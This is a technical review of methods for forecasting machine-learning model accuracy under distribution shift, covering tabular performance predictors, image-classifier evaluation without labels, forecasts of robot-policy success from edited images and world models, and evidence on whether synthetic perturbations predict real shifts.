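An error of one point would satisfy almost any operator, but this was an easy version of the problem. The team introduced all four shifts artificially, and the method predicted performance for a given type of error, so the regression mainly had to estimate how much of a known error was present. The example with missing ages shows that this can be simple. The team left for future work both combinations of errors and types of shift that the regression hadn't seen.

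Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann addressed the second of these. They evaluated the method on various datasets, models and error types, and report that it predicted performance reliably in most cases. It also outperformed several baselines when the data contained errors that nobody had specified. This is encouraging, but a method can outperform its baselines and still be too inaccurate to act on. An operator who wants to set an alarm at a 5-point drop needs to know how far off the forecasts are when the errors are unspecified.

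*Performance Prediction Under Dataset Shift*, a 2022 Dataiku study by Maggio and colleagues, reports forecasting accuracy on ten tabular datasets. The team trained performance predictors on some synthetic perturbations and tested them on others. Two of the predictors are random forests called "ExpertRF", one tagged "amazon" and the other "naver". The "amazon" version is probably the percentile method, since Rukat worked at Amazon. The "naver" version probably follows Naver Labs Europe's *Reducing risks and advancing the decision-making process for Natural language Processing Models*, which predicts the drop in performance from measures of how far the data have shifted.

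The third is an *error predictor*, a model that estimates for each row whether the deployed model got it wrong. The fourth, ATC, comes from Garg and colleagues and uses no perturbations. It sets a confidence threshold on labelled source data and predicts that accuracy on a new batch equals the share of answers above the threshold. The averages and counts in this table come from the forecast errors that the team published for each dataset:

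| Method | Average forecast error | Worst dataset | Datasets with an error above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.068 | 0.132 | 2 |
| ExpertRF (amazon) | 0.071 | 0.217 | 4 |
| ExpertRF (naver) | 0.064 | 0.141 | 3 |
| Error predictor | 0.011 | 0.050 | 0 |

If the "amazon" tag means what it seems to, the percentile method's accuracy on unspecified errors depends heavily on the dataset. Its error was 0.001 on data from a bank's marketing campaign and 0.217 on a dataset of radar signals. On four of the ten datasets it did worse than ATC, which doesn't require a developer to perturb the data. Maggio and colleagues conclude that predictors based on measures of shift aren't expressive enough to generalize to new kinds of shift.

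The error predictor was the most accurate method on all ten datasets, which is the strongest result so far for learning from perturbations. Elder and colleagues describe how to build one. The developer runs the deployed model on labelled data and replaces each label with "right" or "wrong", depending on whether the model's prediction was correct. A second model learns to predict this new label, and its average probability of "right" over a batch is the forecast accuracy.

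Working row by row probably helps because it keeps information that a summary loses. An error predictor could learn that the deployed model is often wrong about customers with no recorded age, even when it is confident. If a new fault left more ages missing, the accuracy forecast would then fall by about the right amount. The forecast might still be wrong if a fault recorded call lengths in milliseconds instead of seconds. A random forest splits each input at thresholds found in training, so it would treat a 90-second call recorded as 90,000 like the longest call in its training data, which the deployed model may have classified correctly.

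Maggio and colleagues computed their unseen perturbations too, so their study doesn't compare forecasts with a naturally occurring shift. Studies of tabular data have often had little choice but to simulate shifts. Elder and colleagues did so because labelled tables with enough natural drift are hard to obtain. Three years later, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) still found benchmarks for tabular shifts lacking, with *Shifts*, the source of the weather example, as a notable exception. In 2026, Leest and colleagues still simulated both of the shifts in their music-streaming data.

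### Tests on real image collections

Images are easier to find because several research groups have independently collected pictures of the same kinds of object. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, tested forecasts on such collections rather than on computer-generated targets. They call the task AutoEval.

They first trained LeNet-5, a small neural network from the 1990s, to read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. To train the performance predictor, they made 3,000 altered copies of the MNIST test set and kept a third for validation. In each copy, they replaced the plain background with a patch of a photograph and applied three of six simple operations, such as rotation or a change in brightness. These changes didn't affect the digits' labels, so the team could compute the classifier's accuracy on every copy.

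The predictor's inputs differ from those in Redyuk's method. Instead of output percentiles, Deng and Zheng used the activations in the network's second-to-last layer, which represent each image as a list of numbers. They summarized a set of images by the average of these numbers and by how they vary together. From the same statistics they computed the *Fréchet distance* between the set and the original training data:

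$$\mathrm{FD} = \|\mu_0 - \mu\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_0 + \Sigma - 2(\Sigma_0\Sigma)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of the activations on the training data, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are those on the new set. The distance is 0 when both the means and the covariances match. Across the altered copies, it had a rank correlation of about −0.91 with accuracy, so accuracy was generally lower on copies further from the training data.

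The team compared two predictors. One fits a straight line from the distance to accuracy, and the other is a neural network that also receives the averages and a summary of the covariances. They then applied both to real images. The digit images came from USPS (scanned from American mail) and SVHN (house numbers in street photographs). They repeated the experiment with a larger classifier that sorts photographs into 12 classes, such as *dog* and *bus*. Its training images came from COCO, and the target images came from Pascal, Caltech and ImageNet. The last column shows results for a simple baseline that counts every answer with a confidence above 0.7 as correct.

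| Real target | True accuracy (%) | Neural network | Straight line | Answers above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 25.5 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 10.1 |
| USPS | 64.1 | 64.1 | 50.1 | 43.6 |
| Pascal | 86.1 | 87.8 | 83.9 | 88.3 |
| Caltech | 93.4 | 89.4 | 79.8 | 93.3 |
| ImageNet | 88.8 | 91.8 | 83.2 | 90.2 |

The digit forecasts are impressive. Accuracy on the two targets differs by almost 40 points, yet the forecasts for the neural network were within about 2 points on both. They used only altered MNIST images, and nobody had chosen the alterations to imitate American mail or house numbers.

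The photograph results are much weaker than they look. The neural network's root-mean-square error was 3.0 points, the same as guessing 89.5% for all three targets, although choosing that number takes hindsight. The network also ranked ImageNet as easier than Caltech, which was the easiest of the three. Counting confident answers did slightly worse than the network on Pascal but better on Caltech and ImageNet, with a root-mean-square error of 1.5 points over the three. But that error rises to 7.0 points with a confidence threshold of 0.9, and a developer can't tell which threshold is right without target labels.

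The straight line's forecast was worst on Caltech, at almost 14 points too low. Deng and Zheng explain that Caltech photographs have plain backgrounds and prominent objects, which makes them very different from the cluttered COCO photographs but easy to classify. The line can only predict lower accuracy as distance increases. The phone system caused a similar error in the company's regression, though that forecast was too high.

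Deng and Zheng also made six new targets, two from each of the three real photograph collections, by altering photographs with operations they hadn't used in training, such as shearing the image or covering part of it. On all nine targets, including the three unaltered collections, the neural network's forecasts had smaller errors than the straight line's. Deng and Zheng consider both methods' estimates reasonable, except the line's on Caltech. The altered targets are partly natural and partly synthetic, which makes them a harder test than most of the tabular ones.

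The evidence covers only five real targets and two classifiers. The photograph classifier started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so one of the three photograph targets was less new to it than the others. The alterations were general-purpose image operations instead of an expert's predictions about a particular deployment. The digit result therefore supports training on a wide variety of perturbations more than it supports anyone's ability to name the right ones.

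Deng and Zheng say they assume that the altered copies can approximate the variation in real data. If the new images showed none of the 12 classes, their system would still produce an accuracy estimate, but it would be meaningless.

Whether a forecast counts as a success on unseen shifts also depends on how much those shifts differ from the ones used to train the predictor. Guillory points out that a predictor may have an advantage if its training included shifts similar to those in the test. For example, training on one kind of blur would largely prepare a predictor for another. Guillory therefore sorted the shifts into two synthetic groups and one natural group to keep similar ones apart. Results on natural shifts have since been less favourable than those on USPS and SVHN. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, 2025), which covers ten prediction methods and 29 datasets, reports difficulty with diverse and complex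 natural shifts.

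## Forecasting robot performance from edited camera images

A performance predictor needs a batch of data from the deployment, and collecting one for a robot requires setting up the new conditions first. *Predictive Red Teaming*, by Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), describes RoboART, a method that forecasts without that batch. It edits ordinary pictures from a robot's cameras to show a change such as blue lighting, and estimates how often the robot would succeed after that change. The team then made the changes in a laboratory and compared the forecasts with over 500 real trials.

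A robot's *policy* is the program that turns camera pictures into movements. Real trials of a policy are slow because somebody has to supervise the robot and put the objects back each time. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a project in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work.

The estimator $\hat R$ doesn't apply directly here, because a picture of a table has no correct label. Whether the arm picks up the right object depends on everything it does over the next several seconds, and a single edited picture doesn't change as the arm moves. RoboART therefore measures how familiar the edited picture is to the policy, as a substitute for success.

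### From edited pictures to a success rate

People first list changes that the robot could plausibly encounter. For each change, the image model Imagen 3 edits held-out pictures that the cameras took at the start of an attempt. The written instructions mostly specify what should stay the same. The instruction for adding a black bin, for example, repeats that the bin must not cover the objects on the mat. Imagen makes four versions of each edit, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that accepts images and text, either picks the best one or rejects all four.

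Such instructions serve the same purpose as label checks for a classifier. If the bin hid the object that the arm should pick up, failure would be little evidence of a fault in the policy. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) uses a different image model to add distracting objects and explicitly requires that the task remain achievable.

The next step is to measure how unusual each edited picture is for this particular policy. The policy's neural network turns a picture $o$ into an internal list of numbers, $\phi(o)$, from which it computes the movement. RoboART compares this list with the lists for normal training pictures and averages the distance to the $k$ closest ones, $o_1$ to $o_k$:

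$$s(o) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_i)}{\|\phi(o)\|\,\|\phi(o_i)\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two lists, so $s(o)$ is close to 0 when the policy represents the new picture much like several familiar ones.

A threshold $\tau$ converts these distances into a forecast. Let $a_0$ be the policy's success rate under normal conditions, measured in real trials, and let $n$ be the number of held-out normal pictures. RoboART sets $\tau$ at the $\lceil (n+1)\,a_0 \rceil$-th smallest of their scores, so that the share of normal pictures above $\tau$ is about equal to the normal failure rate. For a change $f$ with a set $S_f$ of edited pictures, the predicted success rate is one minus the share above the threshold:

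$$\hat a_f = 1 - \frac{\big|\{o \in S_f : s(o) > \tau\}\big|}{|S_f|}$$

The team set the threshold $\tau$ using 70 normal pictures, and its policies succeeded about 65% of the time. This makes $\tau$ the 47th smallest score, with 23 of the 70 pictures (33%) above it. If 90 of 100 edited pictures scored above $\tau$, the forecast success rate would be 10%.

The threshold $\tau$ makes the forecast roughly right for normal conditions, where the success rate is already known. For any other condition, the forecast depends on the assumption that the failure rate rises by as much as the share of unfamiliar pictures. The rule for setting $\tau$ comes from *conformal prediction*, which limits how often new normal pictures will exceed the threshold but gives no such limit for edited pictures. The regressions in the previous section were fitted to many labelled copies to relate outputs to accuracy,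 while RoboART uses only one known success rate.

### Twelve changes in the laboratory

The robot had to grasp a chosen object from a pink mat, using one arm and two cameras. The team trained two policies on more than 3,000 demonstrations. One is a hybrid policy, which plans a path to a point near the object and then switches to finer control. The other is a standard *diffusion policy*, which generates movements by starting from random numbers and removing the noise step by step. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 normal trials.

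The twelve changes were red, green and blue lighting, a red, green or blue mat, two bins, a laptop, a candle, a person close to the table, and a different table height. For each change, RoboART forecast performance from 100 edited pictures, and the team ran each policy at least 20 times under the real condition. The rank correlation between the predicted and observed order of the changes was 0.8 for the hybrid policy, with a forecast error of 0.10, and 0.7 for the diffusion policy, with a forecast error of 0.19.

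Such forecasts could be useful because engineers may misjudge which changes will harm a policy. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person close to the table made hardly any difference. An engineer might have expected the policy to cope with the new height, because the objects had lain in many different places during training. RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would do much more harm than the person, although the edit that imitated the new height was mainly a zoom.

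The team also used the forecasts to decide which extra demonstrations to collect. They collected about 100 under each of the three changes with the worst forecasts for the hybrid policy: blue lighting, the blue mat and the new table height. After further training, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often under these conditions. But it also succeeded two to five times as often under the other colours of light and mat, for which the team had collected nothing. Majumdar and colleagues don't report a comparison with extra demonstrations from conditions that had good forecasts, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from choosing the right conditions.

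### How precise these figures are

Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate. At a true rate of 65%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35/20}$, or about 0.11, so an observed rate of 55% or 75% could easily occur by chance. Majumdar and colleagues describe both forecast errors as roughly within this noise. That is reasonable for a single change but too lenient for an average over twelve changes. If the forecasts had been perfect, noise in the trials would have produced an average error of no more than about 0.09. The hybrid policy's average error of 0.10 is therefore about as low as this experiment could have measured, but the diffusion policy's 0.19 is around twice what chance would explain.

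The correlations are also uncertain, because they come from only twelve changes. The usual approximation for a 95% interval around a correlation $r$ is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{12-3}}\right),$$

which gives 0.42 to 0.94 for the hybrid policy and 0.21 to 0.91 for the diffusion policy. The forecasts were almost certainly better than a random order, but how much better remains unclear. Even these intervals may be too narrow, since three colours of light are hardly three independent tests.

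RoboART's settings matter too. Majumdar and colleagues used different ones for the two policies, and they also published results for many other combinations of $k$ and the number of normal pictures in the comparison set. This table shows what happens when the two policies swap settings:

| Settings | Hybrid policy: correlation, error | Diffusion policy: correlation, error |
|---|---|---|
| $k=5$, 3,000 pictures (reported for the hybrid policy) | 0.78, 0.10 | 0.52, 0.21 |
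| $k=10$, 500 pictures (reported for the diffusion policy) | 0.56, 0.19 | 0.71, 0.19 |

Across all the combinations the team tried, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid policy and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the diffusion policy. Majumdar and colleagues don't explain how they chose the reported settings. An operator with a new policy couldn't choose them by checking forecasts against trials in the new conditions, because the method is meant to replace those trials. Someone who reuses one policy's settings for another may more realistically expect a correlation between 0.5 and 0.6.

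### Real pictures instead of edits

RoboART's forecasts can be wrong because an edit doesn't look like the real change, or because familiarity predicts success poorly. To test the second possibility, the team ran the same calculation on the real first pictures from the trials under changed conditions, so any remaining errors could not come from the editing. The rank correlations were 0.6 for the hybrid policy and 0.8 for the diffusion policy, with forecast errors of 0.20 and 0.21.

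Real pictures didn't make the forecasts more accurate, and the hybrid policy's error doubled. The smaller sample, about 20 real pictures per change compared with 100 edited ones, probably explains part of the increase. Still, errors this large suggest that better image editing alone wouldn't make the method precise.

The diffusion policy's result also depended on an adjusted threshold. The usual one classed most of the real pictures from changed conditions as unusual, so the team reset it as if the normal success rate were 80% instead of 65%. They suspect that 70 normal pictures were too few for this policy, which represents each picture with about 264,000 numbers. The forecasts from edited pictures had not needed this adjustment, perhaps because the edited pictures differed less from normal ones, as the policy represents them, than the real pictures did. If so, those forecasts were partly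 lucky, because the edits were mild enough to offset the overly strict threshold.

### What a single edited picture leaves out

Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Imagen can tint a scene blue, but it doesn't alter the shadows as a real change of lighting would. It also edits each camera's image separately, so the same bin may have different shapes in the overhead and wrist views. Even if the edit is perfect, a policy may succeed in a scene that is unfamiliar to it. RoboART also uses only the first image of each attempt, although problems may start once the arm moves.

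Some changes don't appear in a picture. An opaque bottle looks the same whether it is empty or full of sand, but the full one is much harder to lift. Majumdar and colleagues suggest physics simulators for such cases, since a simulator can change an object's mass directly. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) used simulation to vary the shapes of objects. Tests on a real arm confirmed that some of the simulated shapes reduced success from 90% to as little as 22.5%. The researchers were looking for shapes that cause failure, so these figures don't predict performance on typical objects.

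### Generating the whole attempt

Later work replaces the single picture with a video that depends on the robot's movements. A *world model* takes the current picture and the robot's next movements and generates what the cameras would show next. The policy uses the generated picture to choose another movement, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends. Somebody then judges whether the robot in the video completed the task, so the forecast no longer depends on familiarity.

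Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), a Google DeepMind group that included Majumdar, tested this approach in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot data and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy. To forecast performance under new conditions, they used an image model to edit the overhead picture and a second version of Veo to generate matching views for the other three cameras, so that a bin, for example, would not have different shapes in different views.

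They made four kinds of edit: a coloured cloth as background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They then rebuilt the edited scenes as closely as they could with real cloths, toys and objects. For the policy that did best in normal scenes, the forecasts ranked the toys as least harmful, the cloth as worse and the unfamiliar object as worst, and the results of the real trials largely matched this ranking. The videos also showed that many failures occurred because the robot went for a more familiar object, such as a banana when it was told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

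The Pearson correlation between predicted and real success across these four kinds of change was 0.86. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The team also reports a *mean maximum rank violation* of 0.06. This measure takes, for each condition, the largest real difference in success between it and any condition that the forecast ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences. A single swapped pair whose real success rates were 12 percentage points apart would give 0.06, so the forecast can't have made many serious mistakes about the order.

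The group also compared five policies under each kind of change. Predicted and real success rates were strongly correlated, especially for the cloths and toys. All five policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made them hard to tell apart. The predicted success rates were generally lower than the real ones, in both normal and changed scenes.

Choromanski and colleagues also searched generated scenes for dangerous behaviour. In one generated video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand on the way. It did the same when the team rebuilt the scene with props. The published examples show that some predicted dangers are real, but not how many would be false alarms.

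### Agreement with real trials in 2026

Several teams have since reported higher correlations between generated and real success rates: 0.88 in *PlayWorld* (2026), 0.94 in *PiL-World* (2026) and 0.98 in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which covers six policies in 90 sessions each. In the last of these, the world model received the first picture of each session and the policy's actions, apparently as recorded in the real trial. If so, it reconstructed the outcome of movements that had already happened, which is easier than forecasting what a policy will do when it reacts to generated pictures.

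A high correlation is also easier to get when some policies are very good and others very bad, and success rates varied widely among the policies in *PlayWorld*. The 2026 review *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* cautions that agreement depends on which policies a team tests. A world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that moves the robot into situations absent from the model's training data.

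The offset between predicted and real success varies between world models. The Veo forecasts were too low, but both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) overestimated success, based on only five real attempts per task and policy. Automatic judging can inflate forecasts further. In *RoboWorld* (2026), GPT-4o gave high scores to some videos in which the scene hardly changed. An operator would therefore have to measure the offset for their particular world model and judge, and couldn't assume that it stays the same under new conditions.

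Errors are also common when the robot touches an object. The world model in *RoboWorld* usually generates a stable scene until contact, after which the object may fall apart or change shape. Ma and colleagues, who analysed 324,000 generated video segments, conclude that staying faithful to the robot's actions over a long attempt matters more than realistic individual frames. It may help to use information beyond the picture, as in *Physical Canvas* (2026), which describes a world model of both touch and sight. When the team added supervision on the state of the scene to its training, the average correlation with real success over four tasks rose from 0.60 to 0.89.

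Zhang, Tang and colleagues' *WorldFailBench* (2026) is the most demanding test of forecasts under changed conditions. They used a conventional simulator as the reference instead of a real robot, which let them repeat each condition many times. They looked for pairs of nearly identical scenes where a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points, for instance because an object had moved slightly. They then tested whether seven world models reproduced the difference.

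On 60 such pairs, the best world model for each kind of change correctly predicted the direction of the effect on performance 68.5% of the time for position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size. Repeat runs of the reference simulator were right at least 95% of the time. The world models underestimated the effect on performance in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%, but four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

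The choice of scenes partly explains these results. Zhang and colleagues picked scenes where success changes sharply, so a world model that predicts the same drop at a slightly different angle gets no credit for it. But the models also did poorly at comparing policies on ordinary randomized scenes. The best model had an average correlation of 0.60 with the reference success rates of five policies, compared with 0.94 for a repeat run of the reference simulator. The other six models ranged from −0.31 to 0.26.

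Performance can also drop sharply outside simulators, as when the Google DeepMind robot lost most of its success after the table height changed by a few centimetres. RoboART predicted that drop from zoomed pictures, without generating any video. Nobody appears to have compared RoboART with a world model on the same robot and the same changes, so it is not yet clear whether simulating a whole attempt forecasts performance better than measuring how unfamiliar the first picture of the attempt is.

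## The sceptical view that synthetic perturbations do not stand in for real shifts

Majumdar and colleagues checked their robot forecasts on two policies and twelve changes. A much larger comparison exists for image classification, and it gives synthetic perturbations less support. Taori and colleagues ran 204 classifiers under 213 test conditions, about a billion predictions in all. The classifiers sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Some conditions used ImageNet pictures with one of 20 kinds of perturbation, such as noise, blur, fog or JPEG compression. Others used unaltered pictures from elsewhere:

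- *ImageNetV2* repeats the collection of ImageNet's test set with new photographs.
- *ObjectNet* shows objects in varied scenes and from unusual angles.
- *ImageNet-Vid-Robust* and *YTBB-Robust* consist of video frames.
- *ImageNet-A* contains only photographs that one particular network, a ResNet-50, had got wrong.

By 2020, developers had made models much better at handling synthetically altered images, but Taori and colleagues found that little of this progress carried over to natural distribution shifts.

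### Effective robustness

For the 78 models with ordinary training, clean accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. The squared correlation is 1.00 to two decimal places, and 0.95 for ObjectNet. Taori and colleagues therefore measure whether a model does better under a shift than its clean accuracy implies. They call the difference *effective robustness*:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

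Here $\beta$ converts clean accuracy into expected accuracy under the shift. The team fitted it only to the ordinary models, as a straight line on a log-odds scale, where an accuracy $a$ becomes $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$.

The most accurate model in the study, an EfficientNet-L2 also trained on 300 million images outside ImageNet, has a clean accuracy of 88.3%. The curve predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, to 79.7%. The actual drop is 7.5 points, to 80.8%, so the model's effective robustness is 1.1 points.

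In the study, training on distorted pictures helped one model much more on synthetic shifts than on a natural one. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures distorted with two techniques, DeepAugment and AugMix, averages 58.3% accuracy on the perturbed pictures, compared with 41.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the natural shift, is −0.1 points, compared with −0.8 for the ordinary model.

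Subtracting the curve matters because better models tend to do better on every test. Suppose the clean accuracies of a group of models have a standard deviation of 8 points. On perturbed pictures each model deviates from what its clean accuracy implies by 2 points or so, on natural pictures it deviates by about as much, and the two deviations have nothing to do with each other. The correlation between the two accuracies is still

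$$\frac{8^2}{8^2 + 2^2} = 0.94.$$

Once clean accuracy is subtracted, the correlation is zero. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each point of clean accuracy is worth one point on both tests.)

Something similar seems to have happened in an earlier study of video frames by Gu and colleagues, which found correlations near 0.95 between robustness across frames and accuracy on pictures with altered colours. Taori and colleagues got 0.1 to 0.5 after subtracting the curve, but they also used more carefully checked frames, so the subtraction may not explain the whole difference. Their other evidence is a model trained on pictures with altered colour saturation. It loses only 1% under that perturbation, where an ordinary model loses 12%, but it loses 18% across video frames, almost as much as the ordinary model's 19%.

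### Total accuracy

A buyer who only wants the highest accuracy in use may not care about any of this. Ranking models by their accuracy on perturbed images will often put them in roughly the right order, because that accuracy rises with clean accuracy.

This reply is correct, but it is a weak defence of perturbations, because clean accuracy already gives the buyer a ranking. The perturbed pictures can even make her choice worse. Two large networks in the study, a ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix and a FixResNeXt-101 trained on extra data, both average 65.56% on the perturbed pictures, so a buyer who looked only at that test would rate them equal. Their clean accuracies are 79.9% and 86.3%. The second also has slightly more effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so its accuracy there should be higher by about 7 points or more.

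If two candidates have nearly the same clean accuracy, effective robustness separates them. A perturbation test could be most useful to a buyer in this case, but this is also where the result for the two ResNet-50s counts most against using one.

Effective robustness can also be misleading. Adversarially trained models, which learn from pictures with small changes chosen to fool them, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points when Taori and colleagues scored them on the worst of several neighbouring video frames. But their clean accuracy was so low that they were still about 8.5 points less accurate on this test than comparable ordinary models. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy under the shift from adding a technique to a model. They count a technique as useful only if both measures are positive.

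### Each synthetic shift against each natural one

An average over many perturbations could hide a few good ones. Taori and colleagues checked this by correlating effective robustness under every synthetic shift with effective robustness under every natural one, leaving out the ordinary models. This is a selection from their results:

| Synthetic shift | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Video frames | Worst neighbouring frame | ImageNet-A |
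|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all perturbations | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Average of adversarial attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.84 | −0.12 |

(Both video columns are for ImageNet-Vid-Robust.)

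Some perturbations predict much better than others, but none predicts all the natural shifts. Brightness is the best predictor for ImageNetV2, but its correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about a third of the variation. Fog has a strong negative correlation with the worst-frame test, probably because the adversarially trained models are stable from frame to frame but do badly on low-contrast pictures.

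How a perturbation is implemented also matters. The team tested most perturbations twice, once with published image files and once with its own code. For Gaussian blur, the correlation with ObjectNet was 0.40 with the files and −0.07 with the code. The files had gone through JPEG compression, which may partly explain the difference, and an expert who asks for "blur" is unlikely to specify compression.

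The correlations with ImageNetV2 are low partly because there was little variation left to predict. Almost every model lies within 2 points of the curve, so small measurement errors can hide a real relationship. This applies less to ObjectNet, because its points are more scattered.

There are also cases where robustness did transfer. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix has an effective robustness of 10.2 points. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed pictures was 6.3 points more accurate on YTBB-Robust than one without that training. Compression is common in online video, which may explain it, but training on greyscale pictures helped there too, and Taori and colleagues leave the reason open. They say explicitly that specific perturbations might predict specific natural shifts. (Selecting perturbations by such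 correlations is a method in its own right.)

### Perturbations that nobody wrote for a deployment

An advocate of expert-designed perturbations can object that Taori and colleagues never tested the practice. Most of their perturbations come from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It has 15 kinds of perturbation at five strengths each, a variety meant to indicate general robustness. Nobody could have chosen them with ImageNetV2 in mind, because the differences between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 are hard to identify even in hindsight.

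The study is strong evidence against using a generic average to forecast the effect of an unknown change, but much weaker evidence against the forecast of an engineer who knows that the new camera is noisy. Although this objection limits what the sceptics have shown, it doesn't show that the engineer's forecast would be right. The sceptics can answer that real deployments involve changes that are hard to name as well as the ones on the engineer's list.

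### Real cameras and real lamps

An expert could name changes in camera settings and lighting. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) studied these changes with a real camera in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They showed 2,000 labelled pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one repeatedly, with two ceiling lamps on or off and many combinations of sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

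The team then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 1,000 pictures in several ways and tested each version on ImageNet-C and on new ImageNet-ES photographs. All versions also used crops, resizing and flips. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Added during fine-tuning | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Simple colour changes | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Simple colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 57.4 | 49.1 |
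| Real ImageNet-ES photographs | 51.8 | 55.8 |

Adding DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points and lowered it on the real photographs by 1.3. The fall could be chance, since the test covers only 1,000 different pictures, but there was clearly no gain to match the one on ImageNet-C. A developer who relied on ImageNet-C would have picked the third version, which is 6.7 points worse on real photographs than the fourth. (The fourth had an advantage, because its extra photographs came from the same room and camera as the test.)

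The two accuracies in the first row nearly agree, but only by a coincidence of which settings each dataset includes, so the agreement is not a successful forecast. Real photographs need to be weighted just as perturbations do, and ImageNet-ES gives camera settings that no photographer would choose the same weight as the rest. An ordinary ResNet-50 averages 50.2% over all the manual settings, 32.2% when the camera sets its own exposure, and 80.1% at the best manual setting.

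Another result in the same study favours perturbations. A publicly released ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 61.4% across the manual settings, 11 points more than the ordinary ResNet-50. Baek and colleagues list it as trained on a larger version of ImageNet, so the extra data might explain the gain. But Taori and colleagues tested what appears to be the same network and list it as trained only on ImageNet. If they are right, training on distorted pictures from the start may help with real camera changes even though brief fine-tuning doesn't.

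ImageNet-ES doesn't settle whether a well-chosen perturbation would have predicted accuracy under the real shift. Its comparison averages over all of ImageNet-C, including snow and frost, which are unrelated to a camera's shutter speed. A fairer test would add the noise, blur and darkness measured at each camera setting to the original pictures, then compare accuracies setting by setting.

The follow-up dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, also lacks that comparison in its main results. For *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) took 192,000 photographs under six lighting conditions. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) explains that they photographed printed pictures instead of a screen, so the light in the room had more effect. Across twelve networks, average accuracy was 90.7% on the original pictures. With automatic exposure, it was 59.8% on the first dataset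 and 34.2% on the follow-up. This is awkward for sceptics as well as for advocates of perturbation, because accuracy on real photographs of a screen would have overestimated accuracy on real photographs of prints by 26 points.

Other recent results are mixed. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a fine-tuned image model scored 75.5% on ImageNet-C, one trained from scratch scored 72.2%, and three that learned from another model scored about 71%. The models ranked differently under natural shifts, but the first two scores each come from a single training run. *CNS-Bench* (2025) shows that the ranking of models can change with the strength of a perturbation, which a single average hides. It also reports that fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on a mixture of ordinary and synthetically shifted pictures improved its accuracy on a real shifted dataset. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image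 Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes synthetic benchmarks as effective stress tests but says that studies of real camera faults have stronger causal grounding.

### Estimators that pass on synthetic shifts

Sceptics can also point to ODP-Bench, Yu's 2025 comparison of ten methods that estimate accuracy without target labels. It used 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Each method scored a set of models for each dataset, and it counted as effective if its scores had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the models' true accuracies.

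| Dataset | What changes | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Perturbations of small pictures, 10 classes | 9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Perturbations of small pictures, 100 classes | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Perturbations at the highest severity | 4 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Perturbations at the highest severity | 2 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 9 |
| ObjectNet | Viewpoints | 5 |
| iWildCam | Locations of wildlife cameras | 0 |
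| CelebA | Which people have blond hair | 0 |

Yu concludes that current methods do well on synthetic perturbations and generally fail on natural shifts. The averages support this, with 6 methods effective on a typical perturbation dataset and about 3 on the other 25 datasets. But some individual datasets don't fit the pattern, since more methods work on changes of background and viewpoint than on ImageNet-C.

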